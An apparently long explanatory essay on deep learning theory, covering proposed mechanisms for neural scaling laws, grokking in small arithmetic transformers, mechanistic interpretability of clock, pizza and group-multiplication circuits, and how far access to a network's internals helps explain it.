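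Recent tests of extrapolation give mixed results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Hoffmann's formula describes the original data well, but its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted and predicted models grows. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the formulas to models that all have the same ratio of tokens to weights, then predicts the loss at other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both formulas. On one dataset, the new formula cut the error on the most distant predictions about sixfold when fitted to a limited selection of runs, but barely reduced the error when fitted to all of them. How far one can extrapolate therefore depends on both the formula and the models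 used to fit it.

### Four proposed mechanisms

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but real photographs may vary in far fewer independent ways, and so lie near a surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension d. If a network with N weights divides this manifold into about N regions and fits a linear function in each, the width of a region is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a linear fit grows as the square of the width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Halving the width of the regions therefore cuts the loss 16-fold, which requires four times as many weights in two dimensions and 2⁵³ times as many in 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial tasks in which they could set the dimension themselves.

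Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a network learns many separate skills, which they call quanta, in order of how often they are useful. For example, closing a bracket might be one skill, and continuing a numbered list might be a much rarer one. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), and a network with N weights can learn a number of skills proportional to N, then the frequencies of the skills it has not learned add up to an amount proportional to N^−α. The remaining loss comes from these rarer skills, so it is also proportional to N^−α. The network may learn each skill abruptly, but the total loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills.

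In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore traced the loss to interference between features. A network of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers. If it needs to represent many more than m features, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition, and a feature that is present partly activates others that are not. For random directions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows as m³, and a loss proportional to 1/m falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to Hoffmann's 0.339, and the explanation does not require the frequencies of the features to follow a power law.

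Kernel theory provides another mechanism. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as a power law, ridgeless regression on n examples learns roughly the n strongest modes. If the target's weight on the i-th mode falls as i^−b, the total weight on the unlearned modes falls as n^−(b−1). Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095 would require b = 1.095. The mathematics is almost the same as for skills, since in both cases the loss comes from the unlearned end of a ranked list. But the modes of a fixed kernel exist before training, whereas a network has to acquire skills. The kernel and manifold explanations also overlap, because the dimension of the data affects how fast a kernel's eigenvalues fall.

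### Telling the mechanisms apart

A single exponent is not enough to choose between these explanations. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a manifold of 4/0.076, or about 53, dimensions if Sharma and Kaplan are right. On the skills account, it implies that the frequencies of skills fall as rank to the power −1.076. Both values are possible, and either explanation could be adjusted to fit almost any measured exponent. The implied values also depend heavily on whether the fitted curve includes a floor on the loss.

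| Fit | Size exponent α | Manifold dimension, 4/α | Skill frequencies fall as | Data exponent expected from skills, α/(1+α) | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 53 | rank^−1.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 12 | rank^−1.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 0.348 | 11.5 | rank^−1.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

With the exponent of 1.076, about a third of all uses of skills would involve skills ranked below the first million, compared with under 1 per cent with 1.339. Both mechanisms describe the loss above the floor, so the exponents from the fits with a floor are more relevant.

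Comparing the size and data exponents gives a better test. On the skills account, a network learns a skill only after training on some minimum number of examples of it. The number of skills learned then grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the data exponent should be α/(1+α), which is lower than the size exponent. In the simplest version of the manifold account, D examples lie about D^(−1/d) apart, and the same reasoning as before gives a data exponent of 4/d, equal to the size exponent. Kaplan's fit and Epoch's refit are closer to equality than to the skills prediction, and Hoffmann's original fit lies between the two predictions. The fits are only weak evidence for the manifold account, because Hoffmann's and Epoch's analyses cover largely the same models but disagree about which exponent is larger.

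Intervening on the data would be more convincing. Researchers could build artificial datasets and vary the dimension and the skill frequencies independently. If skills explain the exponent, it should change when rare skills become rarer and stay the same when the dimension changes. If the manifold account is right, the reverse should happen. On the superposition account, neither change should matter much as long as features heavily overlap, but making the network wider should reduce the loss in a known proportion. One of Kaplan's results fits this last prediction poorly. The 6-layer network was 2.7 times as wide as the 48-layer one, so its loss should have been roughly 8 per cent lower if width alone controlled the size term in Hoffmann's formula. The measured difference was at most 3 per cent, although having fewer layers may have cancelled part of the benefit of the extra width.

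In 2026, Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks on random walks over graphs, where the data need not contain any power law, and still found power-law scaling. Such scaling therefore does not require skills whose frequencies follow a power law, although those skills may still produce it in language. One mechanism may also limit small networks while another limits large ones.

### Predicting an exponent from text

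All four mechanisms start from some property of the data or network that is hard to measure in real text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use two properties that researchers can measure. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, which they describe as n^−β. The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict when one can see more of the preceding text. They assume that the remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as n^−γ. (This β is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann's formula.)

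With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P. A model can detect correlations only out to the distance n = P^(1/(2β)), where their strength, n^−β, falls to the level of the noise. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. The excess loss is then n^−γ, so it falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by language models, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. Doubling the usable distance therefore takes about 3.4 (2^1.76) times as much data and reduces the excess loss by about 20 per cent. The predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76 = 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. In both cases, the loss of transformers fell at about the predicted rate as the amount of training text increased.

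They also plotted a separate learning curve for each context length and rescaled the axes by the amounts the theory gives. The curves then fell nearly on top of one another. This supports the proposed mechanism more than a matching slope would, because it tests when longer contexts become useful as well as how fast the total loss falls.

The prediction has no constants fitted to the learning curve, but researchers cannot yet make it entirely before training. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from trained models because there are too many possible contexts to count directly. Several model designs gave the same value, including one that is not a transformer, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The correlations in the Wikipedia articles followed one power law at short distances and another at long distances, and the researchers used the short-distance one. The theory covers only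 models whose performance is limited by the amount of training data. It has been tested on contexts whose useful length is a few tens of tokens, while current models can read over 100,000.

Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet robustly predict scaling exponents across realistic settings, and they cite Cagnetta and colleagues as recent progress. This seems fair, because two successful predictions on small datasets are a good start but do not show how the exponent depends on the number of weights, or whether the theory holds for a trillion tokens of mixed text and code. A useful next test would be to alter the correlations in a text and calculate the new exponent before training the models.

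### From loss to performance on tasks

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave much of a model's behaviour unknown. The loss is an average over all tokens. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, cutting the loss on those tokens from 3 to zero lowers the average by only 0.0003. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed alone shifts the loss by about 0.02. A model could therefore learn arithmetic without any visible change in the loss curve.

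The way researchers score a task can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently, it gets 11 per cent of answers right. With 90 per cent accuracy per token it gets 35 per cent of answers right, and with 95 per cent it gets 60 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities of language models result from such scoring. The change is still real for someone who needs the whole answer, but this explanation may make it easier to predict.

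OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes successful forecasts of the model's final loss, based on runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and of its success rate on a set of programming problems, based on runs that used at most a thousandth. The report also describes a task on which earlier models had got worse with size but GPT-4 did much better. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined published results and found that performance on tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and that small changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

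If Michaud and colleagues are right, we should expect this gap. The total loss can fall smoothly whether a model learns a particular skill early, late or abruptly, so predicting performance on a task would require knowing which skills it needs and how common they are in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues gave a similar warning, comparing the loss to the growth of an economy, which doesn't show which technologies lie behind it.

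### Whether the field is at Kepler's stage

Press coverage of Atanasov and Pehlevan's work on ridge regression compared scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Europa Press suggested that deep learning may still be in a Keplerian phase, with empirical laws but no equivalent of a theory of gravity. Atanasov himself was quoted as saying only that the discovery of Newton's laws of gravity began with scaling laws relating the planets' periods to the radii of their orbits. Simon and colleagues, who include Atanasov, also list neural scaling laws alongside the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Planck.

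As the comparison with Kepler's laws shows, useful laws can come before an explanation and help people find one. But Kepler's exponent of 3/2 is the same for every planet and for the moons of Jupiter, whereas scaling exponents differ between collections of text, and the size exponent changed more than fourfold when Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor. In this respect, a scaling exponent is more like the stiffness of a particular spring. The universal part might instead be the power-law form, or a rule such as γ/(2β) that gives the exponent for each dataset.

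Newton also used Kepler's laws to rule out vortices and to derive the inverse-square force. Researchers cannot yet use the scaling laws in the same way, because a size exponent near 0.34 is compatible with a manifold of 12 dimensions, a ranked list of skills, or interference in a network of limited width.

The comparison with Kepler is weakest on what remains unknown. Kepler did not know what force moved the planets, whereas engineers write the rule that changes the weights and can record every step. Kaplan and colleagues drew a closer parallel with thermodynamics, and hoped for a statistical mechanics from which to derive their laws. Maxwell and Boltzmann already had the laws of motion for molecules, and had to work out what those laws implied for enormous numbers of them. Theorists of deep learning must also describe the data, on which the exponents seem to depend heavily.

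## Grokking, where the learned mechanism can be read

Scaling laws are hard to explain partly because nobody can list what a language model has learned. On small arithmetic tasks, however, researchers have read almost the whole learned mechanism from a network's weights. Networks trained on these tasks also show grokking, a jump in performance on new data long after they have fitted the training data. A theory of grokking has to explain why training moves a network from one solution that fits the training data to another.

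### Generalisation after a long delay

Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect at OpenAI in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic (*Grokking*, 2022). In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round after a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock, so 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. The transformer trained on part of a table listing the answer for every pair of numbers, and had to fill in the rest. It received each number as an unrelated symbol, with nothing to indicate that 12 comes after 11.

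When a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy showed little improvement until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose in the meantime, so an engineer who stopped training at that point, as is common practice, would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

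The delay depended on the amount of training data. In a task on combining rearrangements of five objects, removing 1 per cent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent when the network had 25 to 30 per cent of the table. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Training with weight decay required less than half as much data as most other changes to training, but the division run described above used no weight decay. The network never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with 95 per cent of the table.

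### Addition by rotation

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the mechanisms that networks learn in training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and then worked out how it did the addition.

The network represents each number as a point on a circle. With a modulus of 7, let w be a seventh of a full turn, or 2π/7. The number a then has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network multiplies the coordinates of its two inputs to find the position of their sum:

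cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 3 + 6, the coordinates of 3 are (−0.901, 0.434) and those of 6 are (0.623, −0.782). The formulas give (−0.223, 0.975), which is the position of 2, because nine sevenths of a turn end in the same place as two sevenths. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which it calculates from the coordinates of the sum and those of c.

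| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The right answer always has the highest score, because the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero. But with a modulus of 113 and a single wave, the next best answer would score 0.998, and a little noise could put it ahead. The network Nanda and colleagues studied adds the scores from five waves, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns every 113 numbers. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score −2.0.

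Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, removing parts of the computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent (from an already tiny value). They also found ten directions in the activity of the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations behind most complexity measures, because the changes had the effects that the proposed mechanism implies.

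### The mechanism forms before test accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured a restricted loss, which keeps only those frequencies in the scores and falls as the rotation mechanism improves. They also measured an excluded loss on the training data, which removes the five frequencies from the scores and rises as the network relies less on memorisation to answer the training examples.

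During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised its examples without using the rotation mechanism. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only after this long, gradual change inside the network, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the total size of the weights also fell sharply.

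The new mechanism could improve without any visible benefit because the memorising part of the network adds noise to the scores on unfamiliar pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations, places the jump at the point where the general algorithm becomes competitive with the memorised one.

These measures could not have forecast the jump, because Nanda and colleagues could only identify the relevant frequencies from the finished network. They also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will happen. Other operations may need different measures. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the number of dominant frequencies tracks progress on modular addition, but the balance between sines and cosines works better for multiplication.

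The rotation mechanism also doesn't explain why training moved to it. Andrey Gromov has written down a formula for the weights of a network that solves a modular arithmetic task. A network with those weights entered by hand would answer new pairs correctly for the same reason as a trained one, without having been trained. Simon and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability will become the biology of deep learning, and that their own learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training, will become its physics. For grokking, learning mechanics has to explain why the weights kept changing after the network had fitted its training data.

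### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay. They suppose that the network contains two kinds of circuit (a set of parts that together compute an answer), one that memorises the examples and one that generalises. Once a circuit gets the training examples right, gradient descent can still lower the loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Together, these two effects favour the more efficient circuit, which produces high scores with smaller weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to develop, the network first memorises and later generalises.

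A memorising circuit must store each new example, whereas a generalising circuit handles new examples without changing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that for equally high scores a memorising circuit needs 0.1 units of squared weight per example and a generalising circuit needs 200 units in total. With 3,000 examples, memorising needs 300 units, so weight decay favours generalising. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs only 100 units, so weight decay favours memorising. The two need equal amounts at 2,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays the same.

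They concluded from this that a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size. They called this ungrokking. It is surprising because, although networks often forget old tasks when they train on new examples, here the network already answers every remaining example correctly.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the full table for addition modulo 113, then continued training on only part of it. When that part contained fewer than a certain number of examples, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, and they found similar results on many other tasks. They also measured efficiency more directly. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data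 to produce almost pure generalising circuits. To produce the same scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the generalising networks did not.

The theory also made a less firm prediction, that either one circuit or both could survive near the critical size. If both survive, test accuracy should rise late but remain well below 100 per cent, which Varma and colleagues called semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples and saw clear semi-grokking in at least six, including one that ended at 83 per cent. This shows that semi-grokking is possible, but it supports the theory less than ungrokking does, because the theory did not require semi-grokking to occur. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully, which Varma and colleagues attribute to a series of increasingly efficient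 circuits.

The theory leaves two important parts of the delay unexplained: why generalising circuits develop slowly, which it assumes, and why the time to generalise rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks. It also depends on weight decay, although networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, much as weight decay does.

They also suggest that efficiency may help explain why networks that could memorise random labels generalise on real ones. In the random-label experiment, networks generalised without weight decay, so it can't be the main reason there. The explanation would have to rest on gradient descent's suggested preference for efficiency.

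### Slow feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that generalisation is delayed because the network first fits the training data in the lazy regime, with its initial features nearly fixed, and only slowly learns better ones. The delay occurs only if the initial features suit the task badly and the training set is large enough for feature learning to succeed but too small for the initial features to generalise.

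The main example is a two-layer network trained to compute the square of one combination of the inputs. Its initial kernel strongly favours linear functions, so the network first fits the data partly with a linear function, and the test loss rises. Later the weights turn towards the relevant combination and the test loss falls. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

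Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. This contradicts the idea that grokking always requires the weights to shrink, which Varma and colleagues shared with *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). But the experiment used squared error, while the theory of circuit efficiency concerns the usual classification loss, which keeps falling as the scores for the right answers rise, even after every answer is right. The experiment shows that the theory doesn't cover all grokking, but it doesn't refute the theory for the transformers in which Varma and colleagues tested it.

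The strongest evidence for the lazy-to-rich account comes from changing the scale of the network's output, which controls how much the features change during training. Lowering this scale removed the delay in generalisation in a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied. It also removed the delay on handwritten digits, without changing the starting weights. In another experiment, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising the output scale from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues think weight decay speeds up generalisation by forcing the network out of the lazy regime.

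The two theories make different predictions about several of these interventions.

| Intervention | Circuit efficiency | Lazy to rich | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train without weight decay | No grokking, unless something else favours efficient circuits | Grokking possible | Grokking in some networks |
| Remove most examples after grokking | Return to memorising below a critical size | No clear prediction | Sudden return to memorising |
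| Change the strength of weight decay during ungrokking | Same final accuracy | No clear prediction | Almost the same final accuracy |
| Lower the output scale | No clear prediction | Shorter delay, or none | Delay disappears |

Each theory's best evidence comes from cases that the other does little to explain, so both could be partly right. Slow feature learning could explain why generalising circuits take so long to appear, and efficiency could explain why they come to dominate when weight decay is present. The lazy-to-rich account also fits poorly with the transformer whose mechanism is best understood. That transformer departed from the lazy approximation early in training but still grokked, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

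### Grokking without feature learning

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines parts of both theories. It analyses training as a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards smaller weights among the settings that fit the data.

We can follow this drift exactly in the six-weight model. Suppose the model starts at the memorising solution (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and a weak weight decay shrinks every weight at a rate λ. The model continues to fit the training examples almost perfectly, while the weight on the shared feature grows as 0.8(1 − e^(−λt)) and the test error falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. If λ is 0.001, the shared weight takes about 690 units of time to reach half its final value, whereas gradient descent would remove over 90 per cent of any training error within 10 units. Without weight decay, the model would stay at the memorising solution.

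*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in Gaussian processes and in linear regression, where the model generalises late even though it cannot learn features. It also reports that adding irrelevant inputs can induce grokking on arithmetic tasks. Grokking therefore probably has more than one training mechanism. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

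### Clocks and pizzas

The learned mechanism can also vary between networks with the same test accuracy. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some networks used the rotation method (the "clock"). Others used the "pizza" method, which takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two inputs' positions on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying that line, much like finding which slice of a pizza a point lies in.

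The clock needs to multiply its inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, which weights the information from each input by amounts that depend on the inputs. The pizza needs only absolute values, which rectifier units compute easily. But when two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, and it is hard to tell which line the midpoint is on. The pizza's scores are therefore the clock's scores multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 all equal 2 modulo 7. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in each case, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.90 and 0.22.

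In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. This network reached 32.8 per cent accuracy when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, but 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When they varied how much attention networks could use, those with little usually learned the pizza and those with more learned the clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock.

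Test accuracy alone could not have distinguished these mechanisms, but closer inspection resolved the underdetermination. Some of the evidence was in the networks' outputs, because the two methods give different scores even when they choose the same answers. Inspecting the representations showed where those differences came from, but it left many networks unexplained. Only about 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged numbers in clear circles.

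Later work disputes whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency picks out a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the frequencies single out one answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of learned circuits by studying groups of neurons together, and concludes that both architectures use the same algorithm with equivalent representations.

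Two networks can share an algorithm at this level and still carry it out differently, much as two people can both do long division but lay out the steps differently. The shared algorithm may be enough to explain why both networks generalise, but explaining why a network has low confidence in its answer to 3 + 6 requires the details of how it carries out the algorithm.

### Larger models

Liu and colleagues induced grokking on tasks involving images, language and molecules, so grokking does not require arithmetic. But at least on handwritten digits they had to start the network with unusually large weights, and ordinary training rarely produces such a long delay. Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Modular addition has only one group of memorising circuits and one group of generalising circuits. A language model needs many circuits that probably develop at different speeds so,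 as in Michaud and colleagues' account of scaling, there should be no single jump. Language models also train on so much text, most of it seen only a few times, that they have little chance to fit all of it and then keep training on it.

Researchers have had some success finding the arithmetic mechanism in larger models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. This explains one of the many skills such a model has. Nanda and colleagues needed much manual work to understand a network trained on a single task, and they think larger models will require automated analysis and measures of progress that are not specific to one task.

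## What changes when a system's internals can be inspected

Nanda and colleagues could work out how a small network adds because they had all its weights and could delete any part to see what happened. Physicists have never had this kind of access to a planet or a gas, so their reasons for relying on predictions without a mechanism may not apply to networks. That depends partly on whether full access leads to better understanding or better predictions, and the evidence is mixed.

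### Planets, gases and networks

| | Planets, about 1700 | A gas, about 1850 | A neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by which the system changes | Inferred from observations | Laws of motion known, forces between molecules unknown | Written by engineers |
| What people can measure | Positions in the sky | Pressure, volume, temperature | Every weight and every unit's output |
| Running the same history again | Impossible | Same temperature, but never the same molecular positions | Possible in principle |
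| Changing one part | Impossible | Possible only for the whole container | Possible for any weight, unit or training example |
| Redesigning the system | Impossible | Impossible | Routine |

Simon and colleagues rely mainly on the first two rows when they argue that a theory is hard to develop because networks are complex, not because they are opaque. The rules of training are simple, but they act on huge numbers of interacting weights.

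Each of these advantages has practical limits. Storing the weights at every step of a run with a billion weights and 100,000 steps takes about 200 terabytes, at two bytes a weight. An exact rerun needs the same random seed and the same order of arithmetic, because parallel processors can round their sums differently. The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, and many companies do not release their models' weights.

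Engineers can change the networks that a theory describes (last row), and this can help or harm the theory. Engineers changed the sizes of their models after Hoffmann and colleagues published their formula, whereas publishing a law about Neptune's distance had no effect on its orbit. A law fitted to one design may fail when engineers adopt another. But engineers can also alter a network until a theory applies to it, for example by scaling its output so that training becomes lazy. Newton could not alter Mercury's orbit to fit his theory.

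### Whether access removes the excuse

Researchers who study deep networks can test proposed mechanisms directly. If a theory attributes low test error to some property of the weights, they can look for the property, change it and train the network again. Newton could defend leaving the cause of gravity open because he had no way of finding it, whereas researchers who leave the mechanism of generalisation open are declining to collect available evidence.

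The usual reply is that coarse descriptions would still be useful even if we had complete information. Suppose we knew the position and speed of each of the about 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a litre of air. To find out whether the air will warm a cold spoon, we would still calculate the air's temperature, which is proportional to the average squared speed of its molecules, and ignore almost everything else. Similarly, a theory of loss curves could be the right theory even for someone who knows every weight in a network. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use.

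The reply is right that more detail does not always make a better theory. But temperature is useful because still air at a given temperature and pressure behaves the same way however its molecules are arranged. If someone has just lit a fire in one corner of a room, we can't predict from the room's average temperature where the heat will go next. Someone with a record of the molecules could check which of these situations the room was in. Access to a system's internals therefore lets us check whether the details left out of a coarse theory matter, though it doesn't replace the theory.

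*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on inputs unlike any they were trained on, depending on which algorithm training found. A coarse theory may be enough to predict average error on more data from the same source, but there is more reason to ask for a mechanism when the data will change. Asking for a mechanism assumes that someone with full access to the network can find it.

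### A microprocessor with every wire recorded

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014) retells the joke in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer would come to understand the radio by tracing its parts and drawing a circuit diagram, whereas a biologist would remove a transistor from each of a hundred radios and study the noises they made.

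Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the biologist's approach on a more complicated machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed a virtually identical chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. A simulation built from this wiring can run the original video games and record the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

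Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that are not specific to any game, but a neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might conclude that some cells were specialised for Donkey Kong. An analysis of the wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types although the chip has only one physical type.

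Students of computer engineering learn a different account of the chip, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, perhaps adds the numbers held in two registers, and stores the result. This account hardly mentions individual transistors. Jonas and Kording could not recover this account with standard methods from neuroscience, even with perfect data.

Jonas and Kording's interventions fully met Woodward's standard, since each changed one part of the chip and kept everything else the same. The resulting causal claims were true but shallow. One reason is that a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording think disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Nanda and colleagues' network did only one thing, which may partly explain why removing its parts was so informative, but a language model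 does many things, more like the chip running a game.

The study tested one collection of methods, so it does not show that others would fail. It does show that prediction differs from understanding, because the simulation predicts everything the chip will do without explaining how the chip works. Similarly, we can predict a network's output perfectly by running it on the input, but this does not explain how the network works.

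### Two readings of the same network

Two teams with full access to the same kind of small network reached different conclusions about its algorithm. The network is given any two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects in a row, and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. Addition on a clock face is another example.

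Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. A set of matrices that combine in the same way as the operations they stand for is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it cannot be broken down into smaller representations. The rotation method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices describe rotations.

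For one important representation of the shuffles, a candidate answer's score is the number of objects it puts in the same place as the combined shuffle does, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and a wrong one scores at most 2, because two different shuffles always put at least two objects in different places.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, this representation and a simpler one explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. The simpler one records only whether a shuffle consists of an even or odd number of swaps. Keeping only those two components reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they removed the main matrix product from the hidden units, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving every answer equal probability.

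In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial even-or-odd case. In their account, a typical hidden unit checks one fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The 24 shuffles that do this form what mathematicians call a coset.

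Suppose the network has to combine two shuffles, first b and then a. The unit assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the number of the place from which a moves an object to place 5, and subtracts the number of the place to which b moves the object in place 1. The result is zero if these are the same place, in which case the combined shuffle moves the object from place 1 to place 5, and nonzero otherwise. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify any shuffle.

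The network's scores cannot show which account is right. If the network counts how many of these facts are true of both the combined shuffle and a candidate answer, the result is the number of objects that both put in the same place, which equals the matrix score plus 1. Stander and colleagues point out that a correlation between the network's scores and the matrix scores therefore fits both accounts.

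They also intervened on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both shuffles' contributions to the hidden units left accuracy at 100 per cent, but reversing only one reduced it to zero, as we would expect if the contributions have to cancel. They then replaced the rectifiers, which ignore negative sums, with units that respond equally to positive and negative ones. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account does not predict.

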